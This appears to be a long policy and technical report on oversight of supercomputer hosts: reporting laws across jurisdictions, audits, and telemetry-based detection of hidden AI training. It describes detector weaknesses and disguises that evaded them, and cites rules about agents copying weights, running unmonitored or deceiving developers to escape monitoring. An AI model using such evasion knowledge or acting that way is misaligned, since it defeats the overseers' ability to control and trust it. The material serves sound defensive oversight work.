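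Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings inconvenient for the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

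The claim about reporting lines depends on two anonymous people, neither of whom gave an example of a changed finding. It is more worrying that the centre stopped publishing its results. When it published them, outside researchers could compare them with their own, whoever the centre's staff reported to.

The NSA has a different conflict of interest because it judges how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are and also wants to use them. Defense One cites reporting that the agency has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos, both to test American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. That makes the agency knowledgeable, but it isn't a neutral judge.

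### Lessons from seven other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines how seven American regimes get private organisations to follow security rules. The rules protect chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards and government secrets that contractors hold. The successful regimes have a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards that matter to the organisations. If one of these is weak, more organisations tend to ignore the rules.

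The clearest lesson is that self-assessment can miss basic security gaps. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and other organisations to assess their own protection of patient data. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until auditors found in 2019 that some lacked multi-factor login. It now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment.

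Outside checks can fail too. Some companies that sold security scans for the payment card industry missed known weaknesses and certified merchants who still had them. Officials who regulated chemical plants did not update their cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and the law behind their programme expired in 2023. Rules about AI would probably go out of date even faster.

Oak Ridge does well on three of Mitch and colleagues' four elements when it oversees its tenants. Its staff understand the machine, the rule about approved scope is clear, and losing access is a serious penalty. Verification is weaker, because the progress reports are a form of self-assessment. But OLCF owns the computers and can look at a suspicious job the same day, an advantage the health department never had.

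The comparison is less favorable when the host itself is under suspicion. A private owner's staff may understand the machine well, but no outside body routinely checks what they run on it. Mitch and colleagues consider a range of schemes for AI developers, from voluntary cooperation to compulsory government standards. One scheme would make good security a condition of selling AI to the government. That could work for OpenAI at Los Alamos, but a hedge fund that sells nothing to the government would have no reason to take part.

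Supercomputers should be easier to inspect than hospitals because there are fewer of them. The health rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the department had only 60 investigators, or one for every 17,000 organisations. If a country had a hundred clusters large enough to need inspecting, the same 60 people could spend months on each one.

Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which regimes produce the best security, because organisations publish so little about their own. Their cases are good evidence that people overstate their compliance when nobody checks, but much weaker evidence that audits prevent attacks.

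### Should outsiders check the jobs?

Independent audits are useful even when the host is honest. A laboratory that reports unapproved AI on its machine embarrasses itself and may lose funding, so its managers have some reason not to search thoroughly.

The most obvious objection to outside audits is secrecy. Los Alamos can't show its weapons simulations to an auditor without a security clearance, and a careless or dishonest auditor could leak an AI company's valuable training method. Governments partly address this by using auditors with clearances and by producing two versions of each report, one classified and one public. These measures protect the secrets, but they require the public to trust the auditors.

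Cost depends on how much the auditors try to examine. The month-long training run described earlier would take about sixty jobs on a machine with Frontier's time limit. If an auditor picked 1% of all jobs at random and checked them closely, the chance of picking at least one of the sixty would be

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

If auditors checked 5% of jobs, it would be about 95%. On a cluster like Bear, which runs 250 jobs on a typical day, they would check twelve or thirteen a day. They would have less work if they concentrated on the jobs that use the most GPU time. Random checks at this rate would catch a single short job only 5% of the time, and all these figures assume that the auditor recognises AI training on sight.

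Expertise is scarcer than money. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency able to test the top models for dangerous abilities, and the agency is unlikely to have staff to spare for university clusters. Auditing those clusters requires less skill. An experienced administrator can notice that a job labeled as a catalyst simulation is reading terabytes of English text without knowing how dangerous a model is.

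The national laboratories already employ people like that, so they could check one another, with Argonne's staff sampling Oak Ridge's jobs and vice versa. This would cost little, and the reviewers would have less reason to protect the laboratory they were visiting. But they would all still work for contractors of the same department, so this wouldn't help much if the department wanted to hide the work.

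## What does the law require the host to report?

American and European laws put most AI reporting duties on developers. The owner of a cluster may have to report a break-in or the cluster's electricity use, and a bank or fund must report failures that disrupt its business. But no American or European rule now in force appears to require a host to tell the government that a large AI job is running on its machine. A company that builds models on its own cluster has to report as a developer, and a regulated bank that did the same would have to report as both a developer and a bank.

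### The American rule on large clusters

The United States briefly had a rule aimed at hosts. President Biden's executive order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. AI developers had to report much more, including planned training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected them and the results of safety tests.

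Until Commerce chose its own limits, the reporting requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any cluster that was in a single data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

In January 2024, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developers. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Owners would email the department every quarter about any qualifying cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. An owner with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. Universities and research centres would have counted as companies, though it isn't clear how the rule would have applied to a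 machine like Frontier, which the government owns and a contractor runs. Commerce thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the limits.

The reports would have covered the size of a cluster but not the jobs run on it, so the host would have had nothing new to report if a tenant secretly trained a model on a cluster that Commerce already knew about.

President Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms. This removed the main basis for Commerce's rule, which was still unfinished. The order's reliance on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure military supplies, had already "stirred some controversy", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

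### Would the old threshold have caught Fire-Flyer II?

Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order set a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second without specifying the numerical precision, which affects a chip's speed. Commerce's proposal excluded the sparsity shortcut and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it didn't name a precision either. The calculation here uses 16-bit speeds because AI companies usually quote those.

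Fire-Flyer II, the hedge fund cluster that DeepSeek used, had a 16-bit peak of about 3.12 × 10¹⁸ operations a second:

10²⁰ ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 32

So the cluster had about 3 percent of the computing power that would have made it reportable. Its connections would also have been too slow under the 2024 proposal, which raised the minimum from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, because each node had a 200-gigabit link. High-Flyer is Chinese and was never subject to the rule, but an American fund with an identical cluster wouldn't have had to report it either.

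The same test gives these results for other machines in this reference. Those in Europe were outside the rule and are there for scale.

| Machine | 16-bit peak (operations/s) | Share of the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank cluster, 256 cores | 1.3 × 10¹³ (64-bit) | 0.00001% |
| Venado | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5% |
| Fire-Flyer II | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| Isambard-AI | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5% |
| Alps | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 11% |
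| Equinox (planned) | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ | 23% |
| JUPITER | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 24% |
| Solstice (planned) | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 225% |

Only Solstice passes. Counting at 8 bits would double the figures for the GPU machines, which still wouldn't bring in any of the others.

Even a cluster just below the limit, running at 40% utilisation, could have completed a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The developer would have had to report a run larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, but one trying to hide such a run would probably not have reported it.

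The drawback of a lower threshold is that it would cover many ordinary cloud companies and research centres. If Commerce had set it at the level of Fire-Flyer II, it would now apply to anyone with about 1,400 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and that number would fall with each new generation of chips.

### What executive order 14409 asks for

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, does not require owners to report their clusters. Its voluntary testing scheme is only for developers. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that directive does not require the host to report a break-in.

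The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria for covered models are too narrow. It also describes a related presidential memorandum, issued three days after the order, that directs the defence and energy secretaries and intelligence officials to work with industry on data centre security, which could include joint testing and technical support. This is the closest current American policy comes to covering the host, but it offers help and does not require the host to report anything.

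Critics have mostly focused on how the government picks the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, and proposes giving the assessments to research centres that already do classified work for the government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU's published legal powers to demand information and evaluate models. Both proposals would make model testing more credible but wouldn't help anyone find a model that its developer had not declared.

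### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

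SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If an intruder copied a frontier model from a supercomputer and nobody had yet been killed or injured, SB 53 would not by itself require a report. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

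An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have regulated hosts directly. It would have required operators of clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 doesn't include these duties.

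New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the act, but the reporting duty does not apply to a bank that runs somebody else's model.

These laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

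### Identifying the customers of cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American companies renting out computing power verify the identity of every foreign account holder, much as banks must identify their customers. According to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the proposal also covered accounts whose beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the customer, is foreign. Breaking the rules could bring civil or criminal penalties.

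Cloud companies would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's transaction could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" of such a transaction included awareness that it was highly probable, and that officials could infer this awareness from wilful blindness. Order 14110 also called for foreign resellers of American cloud services to keep similar records, including customers' payment details and internet addresses.

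The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, and no final version appears to have followed. The proposal still has some legal basis because it rests partly on an order Trump issued in January 2021, but the part about AI training came from order 14110, which has been revoked.

Even if Commerce had finished the rule, an American customer could have trained any model without triggering a report, and so could an intruder using an American customer's stolen login. The rule was meant roughly for foreign companies openly renting very large numbers of chips, and it would have worked better against them.

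Export controls now impose some of these requirements. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on AI chip exports and attached security and reporting conditions to some foreign data centres. At the same time, the department warned that knowing a chip will be used to train AI models can trigger a licence requirement, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. In March 2026 it withdrew a later draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

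### The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. The provider can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the amount of compute used to train it.

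Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They must also protect the models and the physical infrastructure they depend on. A developer that rents a cluster therefore needs the host to meet a security standard, and would normally write this into the contract. The host then owes that duty to the developer rather than to the regulator.

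A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, sets deadlines for incident reports. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a case where the model copies itself elsewhere. The code covers theft from a supercomputer better than California's definition does, because the developer must report the theft even if nobody is hurt.

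The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk AI systems, which are a different category.

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. It also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a model goes on the market. A European weapons laboratory that copied Los Alamos's arrangement with OpenAI could keep its own use outside the Act, though the company would still have duties for the version it sold to the public. A university could train a very large model on JUPITER purely for research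 and have no duties to the AI Office until it released the model for other uses.

The rule is harder to apply to trading firms. It doesn't cover a model that only forecasts prices, however much compute was used to train it, because such a model isn't general-purpose. If a fund trained a large language model for its own analysts, whether the rule applied would depend partly on whether the model was essential to a service the fund sold. The Act's explanatory text could be read to exempt purely internal models, and a fund would have a strong incentive to read it that way.

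The closest thing the EU has to a register of clusters is an energy reporting rule. Owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their power capacity and electricity use every year, unless the site serves only defence or civil protection. Fire-Flyer II's GPU nodes would draw about 3 megawatts, so a European fund with a similar machine should appear in the figures. An official could tell from them that the cluster exists and roughly how busy it is, but not whether it is forecasting prices or training a language model.

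### China and Britain

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules don't cover an organisation that develops a model only for internal use. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) recommends that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety policies like those in the EU's code and American state laws.

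Chinese hosts must report serious security incidents. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, most network operators have four hours to do so, and operators of critical infrastructure have one. If the alleged theft from the Tianjin supercomputing centre was close to the size the sellers claimed, the centre would presumably have had to report it once it noticed. These reports go to officials and needn't be made public.

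Britain has no law requiring frontier developers to report large training runs, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, focuses on infrastructure. It would cover data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company runs one only for its own use, and operators would have to give first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours. The bill would therefore cover a 3-megawatt commercial data centre but not a fund's private cluster of the same size.

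### Do financial rules reach a bank's own cluster?

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, investment firms and most managers of large hedge funds. Its rules on managing risk cover all their computer systems, including machines they own. A covered firm must keep an inventory of its equipment, control who can use it and test its defences. A research cluster belongs in that inventory even if no customers use it.

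Under DORA, firms must report only major incidents. They must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. To count as major, an incident normally has to affect a critical service. The classification also depends on factors such as how many clients it affects, how long it lasts and what data the firm loses. Suppose an analyst at a Paris fund trains an unapproved language model on the fund's cluster at night for a month, while trading continues and no data leaves the building. This would probably be a disciplinary matter that the fund did not have to report.

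The Act is stricter about outside suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and give it to supervisors on request. Contracts that support critical functions must give the firm and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier. Companies in the same group count as suppliers. If a European fund used a cluster owned by a sister company, as DeepSeek used High-Flyer's, the arrangement should appear in the register. European supervisors also directly oversee the technology companies they consider critical to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

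National central banks are not on DORA's list of covered firms. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, also leaves central banks out of its definition of public administration. So neither law covers the machines that Europe's central banks use to forecast the economy, although national rules and the central banks' own policies may cover them.

Since 2022, American banks have had to notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of a serious computer-security incident. The rule doesn't cover hedge funds, and it too depends on disruption, such as customers losing access to their accounts.

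Financial rules therefore allow a supervisor who already suspects something to ask a European bank for its inventory, access records and contracts. But the rules exist to keep payments and trading working, so an unauthorised model that doesn't disturb either is unlikely to prompt a report.

### Reporting an incident that an AI agent causes

The United States is also moving towards compulsory reporting of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but it requires a detailed rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gives the main deadlines as 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. The rule missed its September target and was still pending White House review on 10 November,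 according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. National laboratories are in a different position because federal agencies must already report security incidents to CISA within an hour of identifying them, including those on contractor-run systems.

None of these rules was written for AI agents that exceed their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is about such agents, and uses the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where companies test models. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, and one of the last is "Notify Government".

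The three agencies define an SI control incident as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. NSA (2026) gives examples such as an agent reaching systems it isn't supposed to use or moving sensitive data elsewhere. Organisations should pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored, which is very close to a rogue deployment on a shared cluster.

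The word "uninstructed" excludes most other unauthorised AI. If a chemist tells an agent to train an unapproved model, the agent is following instructions. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden commands, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed too. An intruder with a stolen login causes an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A host that hides its own work won't follow voluntary advice about notifying the government.

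The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so a supercomputer centre whose tenant brings an agent might reasonably think it doesn't apply to the centre. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. It doesn't list the machine's owner, unless the owner also has one of those roles. Yet the owner may be the only party that can see an agent's jobs across several accounts.

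### Should hosts report how their machines are used?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, University of Cambridge, 2024) proposes going beyond a list of clusters by having operators of the largest data centres send auditors continuing, anonymised reports on how their chips are used. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and compare what they found with the reports. Governments could make access to advanced chips depend on taking part, which would give companies a strong reason to cooperate.

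Belfield wrote while Executive Order 14110 was still in force and expected its reporting duties to become stricter, but they ended four months later. The proposal would now have to start by creating the basic register of clusters that Belfield took for granted.

The burden of that register looks small. Commerce estimated that its 2024 proposal would take all the new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Usage reports would take more work to design, but schedulers already record most of the necessary data. The main expense would be paying people to check the reports.

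In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds. The threshold test supports part of this objection, since a limit high enough to exempt ordinary hosts would have missed a cluster that later trained language models. Usage reports could be more selective if hosts reported only projects that used more than, say, a million GPU-hours in a month, whatever the size of the machine.

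That would need a breakdown by project. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about three million GPU-hours on Solstice, or 4% of the machine's monthly capacity, so an official who saw only the total could not detect it.

A more serious objection is that usage reports could reveal secrets, such as when a company was training a new model or when a weapons laboratory was unusually busy. Commerce promised to keep its reports confidential, but the Congressional Research Service points out that under the newer scheme, storing sensitive details about AI in federal systems makes those systems attractive to attackers. Belfield wants auditors to learn whether a chip is in use without learning what it calculates. This protects secrets well, but the auditor has to take somebody else's word for whether the work was AI.

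Evasion is a harder objection to answer, because dishonest hosts could lie, move work abroad or keep each machine below the limit. Belfield's plan also assumes that frontier training stays concentrated in a few enormous, visible data centres, and he acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for it. Still, a false report is useful evidence if an inspector later finds that it doesn't match the electricity bill. At present, an American trading firm can usually leave its cluster unreported without breaking any rule.

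The table lists the main reporting duties for each kind of host as of December 2026. It leaves out duties under contracts and under laws on stolen personal data, which can apply to any host.

| Host | Whom it must tell | About what | Must it report AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national laboratory | The Department of Energy, which tells CISA | Security incidents | Not under these rules |
| US cloud company | CISA, if the delayed rule covers it | Substantial cyber incidents, once the rule is in force | No; the customer-identification rule is unfinished |
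| US bank with its own cluster | Its federal banking regulator | Incidents that seriously disrupt the bank, within 36 hours | No |
| US trading firm with its own cluster | Usually nobody | No general duty concerning the cluster | Only if it becomes a frontier developer |
| Frontier developer with its own data centre | California; New York from January 2027; the EU's AI Office if it offers the model there | Safety incidents and risk assessments; in the EU, also models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, as the developer |
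| EU cloud or commercial data centre | The national cybersecurity authority and the energy reporting scheme | Significant incidents, with first notice in 24 hours; yearly energy use | No |
| EU bank or large fund manager | Its financial supervisor | Major technology incidents; its register of suppliers | No, unless it provides a general-purpose model |
| EU national central bank | Depends on national law | Outside DORA and NIS2's public administration rules | No |
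| Chinese cluster operator | The cyberspace authorities | Serious security incidents, usually within four hours | Only if it offers generative AI to the public |

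## Would the operator notice an unauthorised AI job?

An honest operator would probably notice a large unapproved training run, because it would occupy hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks and other users would complain about the queue. A finished model running on two GPUs is much easier to miss. Both jobs may well leave evidence in the machine's monitoring data. *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (Cankur, 2026) describes modern supercomputers as collecting large amounts of telemetry through always-on monitoring services. But operators mostly use this data to keep the machine efficient, and someone has to decide to compare it with each project's stated plans.

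If the host is honest and the user is either dishonest or an intruder with a stolen login, the host can trust its own logs and sensors unless the intruder has gained administrator powers.

### Comparing jobs with the approved project

The easiest check uses records the scheduler already keeps. For the chemist simulating a catalyst, the project application should give the expected programs, the typical job size and the total computing time. Once a month, a member of staff could list the project's jobs, sort them by GPU time and look for any that don't fit the application, such as a run of long jobs at an unusual size.

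Staff could also compare each job with the user's earlier ones. *A Scalable Pattern Mining Workflow for Interpretable Machine Log Analysis* (2026) covers logs from the first three months of 2026 on an exascale supercomputer, one that can do at least a quintillion operations a second. In those logs, jobs by the same user often produced messages with a similar pattern over time.

A change in a project's usage pattern is a reason for the operator to ask about it, but it doesn't prove misuse, because patterns also change when students join, methods fail, or tests turn into full-scale runs. A chemist who starts using a small neural network to speed up a catalyst simulation would stand out about as much as one who starts training a chatbot.

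The records may also contain too little detail to identify an unauthorised job. Copos and Peisert (2020) point out in *Catch Me If You Can* that job logs usually record only the program's name, which may be just "a.out", the default name for a newly compiled program on many systems.

### Identifying the software

The contents of a program file are better evidence than its name. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, propose that the host check whether a program resembles what the user normally runs, what the project normally runs, or anything on a list of forbidden software. They measure resemblance with fuzzy hashes, short fingerprints that change only slightly when the file changes slightly. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it can only find exact copies.

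Researchers tested a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to see whether it could identify which application a program file belonged to. They used 5,333 files from 92 scientific applications on a University of Basel cluster, and included some applications that the classifier had never seen and had to label as unknown. It scored 90% on F1, which combines the share of its identifications that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The researchers think a user who suddenly runs completely different software may be working outside the project's purpose, or may be an intruder with stolen credentials. However, all the files came from the centre's own software collection, so none had been disguised as another application.

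Jakobsche later worked on a tool that collects such fingerprints from running jobs. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the tool on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, in which 12 volunteers ran 13,448 jobs in about three months. One program had a meaningless name and location, but its fingerprints perfectly matched a known copy of the climate model ICON, and it loaded supporting software typical of climate work.

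AI work is harder to identify this way because so much of it uses Python. A Python job normally appears under the name of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code, whatever the code does. SIREN addresses this by listing the Python packages that the interpreter has loaded. In a chemistry project, a package for running language models would be a strong clue, but a general neural-network package would be a weak one because many scientists now use those.

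SIREN also misses programs that users package in certain ways, and it collected data only from people who had agreed to take part. A host that wanted to catch dishonest users would have to make participation compulsory.

### Processor and memory use

An operator can tell very little about what a GPU is calculating from how busy it is. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) examines a month of jobs on Perlmutter, NERSC's GPU supercomputer, that used VASP, a program for simulating materials atom by atom. At their busiest, at least 90% of the jobs used more than 82% of the GPU's capacity, and most came close to the maximum, much as an AI training run would.

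Memory use was more distinctive. Only 5% of the VASP jobs used more than about 34% of the GPU's memory. A large language model uses far more than that, because its weights stay in memory while it runs. So if the chemist's jobs had always used a fifth of the memory and now used nine tenths, the change would be worth checking. Some other simulations also fill the memory, so the operator should compare the jobs with those of similar projects rather than with all jobs on the machine.

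Combining several measurements works better than relying on one. Gallo, White and colleagues at the University at Buffalo used job accounting and performance data to show that widely used scientific programs have characteristic signatures. These signatures can help classify jobs whose program is unknown.

### Power draw

A computer's power draw rises and falls as a program alternates between calculating, moving data and waiting. Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert used a single sensor on the power supply of a 36-node rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to record 12 scientific benchmark programs, 50 times each. They then trained a classifier on the recordings.

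Copos and Peisert's classifier reached up to 97% precision (the share of identifications that are right) and 95% recall (the share of real cases found). Results varied a lot between programs. When each program had the rack to itself, the classifier identified three of them every time but another only 3% of the time. Accuracy fell when the researchers added the recorded power draw of other programs to imitate a busy rack. With ten others added, one demanding program still scored about 93% on both measures because it used enough power to stand out. A small job would have been much harder to find.

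Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the approach on one IBM server, running known benchmarks one at a time. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 98% on one version of the benchmarks and 85% on another, which they ran with varying numbers of parallel processes. They wanted to match computing jobs to the available electricity, so they had no reason to test users who hid their work.

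In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (2024), Oak Ridge researchers Karimi, Sattar and colleagues matched the scheduler's records of 1.6 million real jobs on Summit in 2021 with second-by-second power readings from every node. This gave them a separate power curve for each job instead of one for a whole rack. They fed about 200,000 of the jobs into software that groups similar curves, and it put roughly 60,000 into 119 usable groups. The rest fell into groups that were too small or too mixed to be useful.

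A classifier then assigned jobs to the right group 86% of the time, or 93% when there were only 17 groups. But after training on nine months of jobs, it was right only 49% of the time on jobs from the next three months. It was much better at recognising that a later job belonged to none of its groups, with an accuracy of 82 to 91%.

That second ability is the more useful one for catching misuse, but other kinds of work can also produce a new power curve, and an AI job may not produce one. Most machine-learning jobs on Summit were in the same high-power category as most aerodynamics jobs, so an engineer with an aerodynamics project could have trained a neural network without its power use looking unusual.

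None of these power studies tested users who were trying to hide, and Copos and Peisert explicitly exclude them. Better sensors may improve the results for honest users. *Minos* (2026) recorded the power of AMD GPUs every one or two milliseconds. It couldn't do the same on NVIDIA GPUs at the Texas Advanced Computing Center because that required administrator privileges, which the centre's own staff would have.

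### Files and network connections

Unless the user trains the model on the cluster, they have to copy its weights there. A model with 70 billion weights is a 140-gigabyte download. Climate scientists and geneticists routinely move files of that size, and the download would fill about 0.00002% of Orion, Frontier's shared file system.

A file's contents are a better clue than its size. The operator could keep the fingerprints of popular open models and search its storage for exact copies. The search would also find researchers who have the models legitimately, but a list of approved AI projects would account for most of them. The search would miss modified models and stolen ones that had never been public. Weights that a user trained on the cluster and then copied out would look like any other large set of results.

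Network traffic can also help tell jobs apart. Halawa, Díaz Redondo and Fernández Vilas (2023), in *Unsupervised KPIs-Based Clustering of Jobs in HPC Data Centers*, compared many kinds of measurement from a computing centre in Galicia, Spain, and found that network traffic separated types of job best.

Someone who wants to chat with a model on a compute node, or offer it to other people, needs a connection that stays open or keeps reopening. A model that generates 1,000 tokens a second, at about four characters each, sends 4 kilobytes a second, which wouldn't set off an alarm for large transfers. The connection's duration would be more unusual, since many simulations exchange no data with the outside world while they run. But interactive notebooks and remote graphics also hold connections open for hours, and a model that works through a prepared file of questions needs no such connection.

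### A detector for users who hide

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a detector against users who try to hide their training. Once a second, the detector reads nine measurements that NVIDIA GPUs already take, including power, temperature, memory in use and the amount of data going in and out. This doesn't measurably slow the job. The detector doesn't read the model's weights or data, so a host could use it even on tenants with valuable secrets.

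The detector divides the readings into short windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 statistics for each one, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. It passes these to 400 decision trees, each a sequence of simple tests, and combines their outputs into a probability that the GPU is training a model.

Training leaves a trace because it takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same text. Two thirds of the training arithmetic is spent working backward through the network to calculate how each weight should change. A user can spread this work out or do less of it, but can't train the model without it.

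One snapshot isn't enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari looked at the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in 286 set-ups that weren't training. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio was in the normal range for training. The detector therefore also uses how its measurements change over time.

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, about 117 GPU-hours in total. AI training accounted for 867 runs, and the researchers disguised 421 of those as something else. Another 352 ran AI models that were already trained, and 185 did other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Overall, the detector was right 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training.

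In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises to evade the detector, then retrained it on them. The detector initially caught some disguises less than a tenth of the time, but once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

A real user might invent a new disguise, so the researchers also grouped the disguises into 20 families and tested the detector on each family after leaving that family out of its training. Average accuracy was 95.2% for 18 of the families. The other two relied on inside knowledge of an earlier version of the detector, and including them lowered the average to 92.2%. The detector did worst on one of those two, catching only 42.6% of the hidden training.

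So it is worth keeping the detector's details secret and sharing examples between supercomputer centres, because a disguise that works at one centre could be useless at the next. The detector also caught at least 99.6% of the training in every family that used several GPUs together. This is encouraging because those GPUs have to exchange data in ways that are hard to disguise, and anyone training a large model needs a lot of them.

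However, the tests used at most eight GPUs in one node and only NVIDIA hardware, while LUMI has about 12,000 AMD GPUs. *Minos* reports that the two companies' tools measure utilisation differently, so a centre like LUMI would need to collect its own examples. Rahman and Tajdari list predictive analytics, the category closest to economic forecasting, among the untested workloads.

The detector is also only as trustworthy as its readings. An honest host can rely on them, but Gargiulo and Kulp warn that they pass through software the operator controls, so an outside inspector would want separate sensors.

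### How many false alarms could staff handle?

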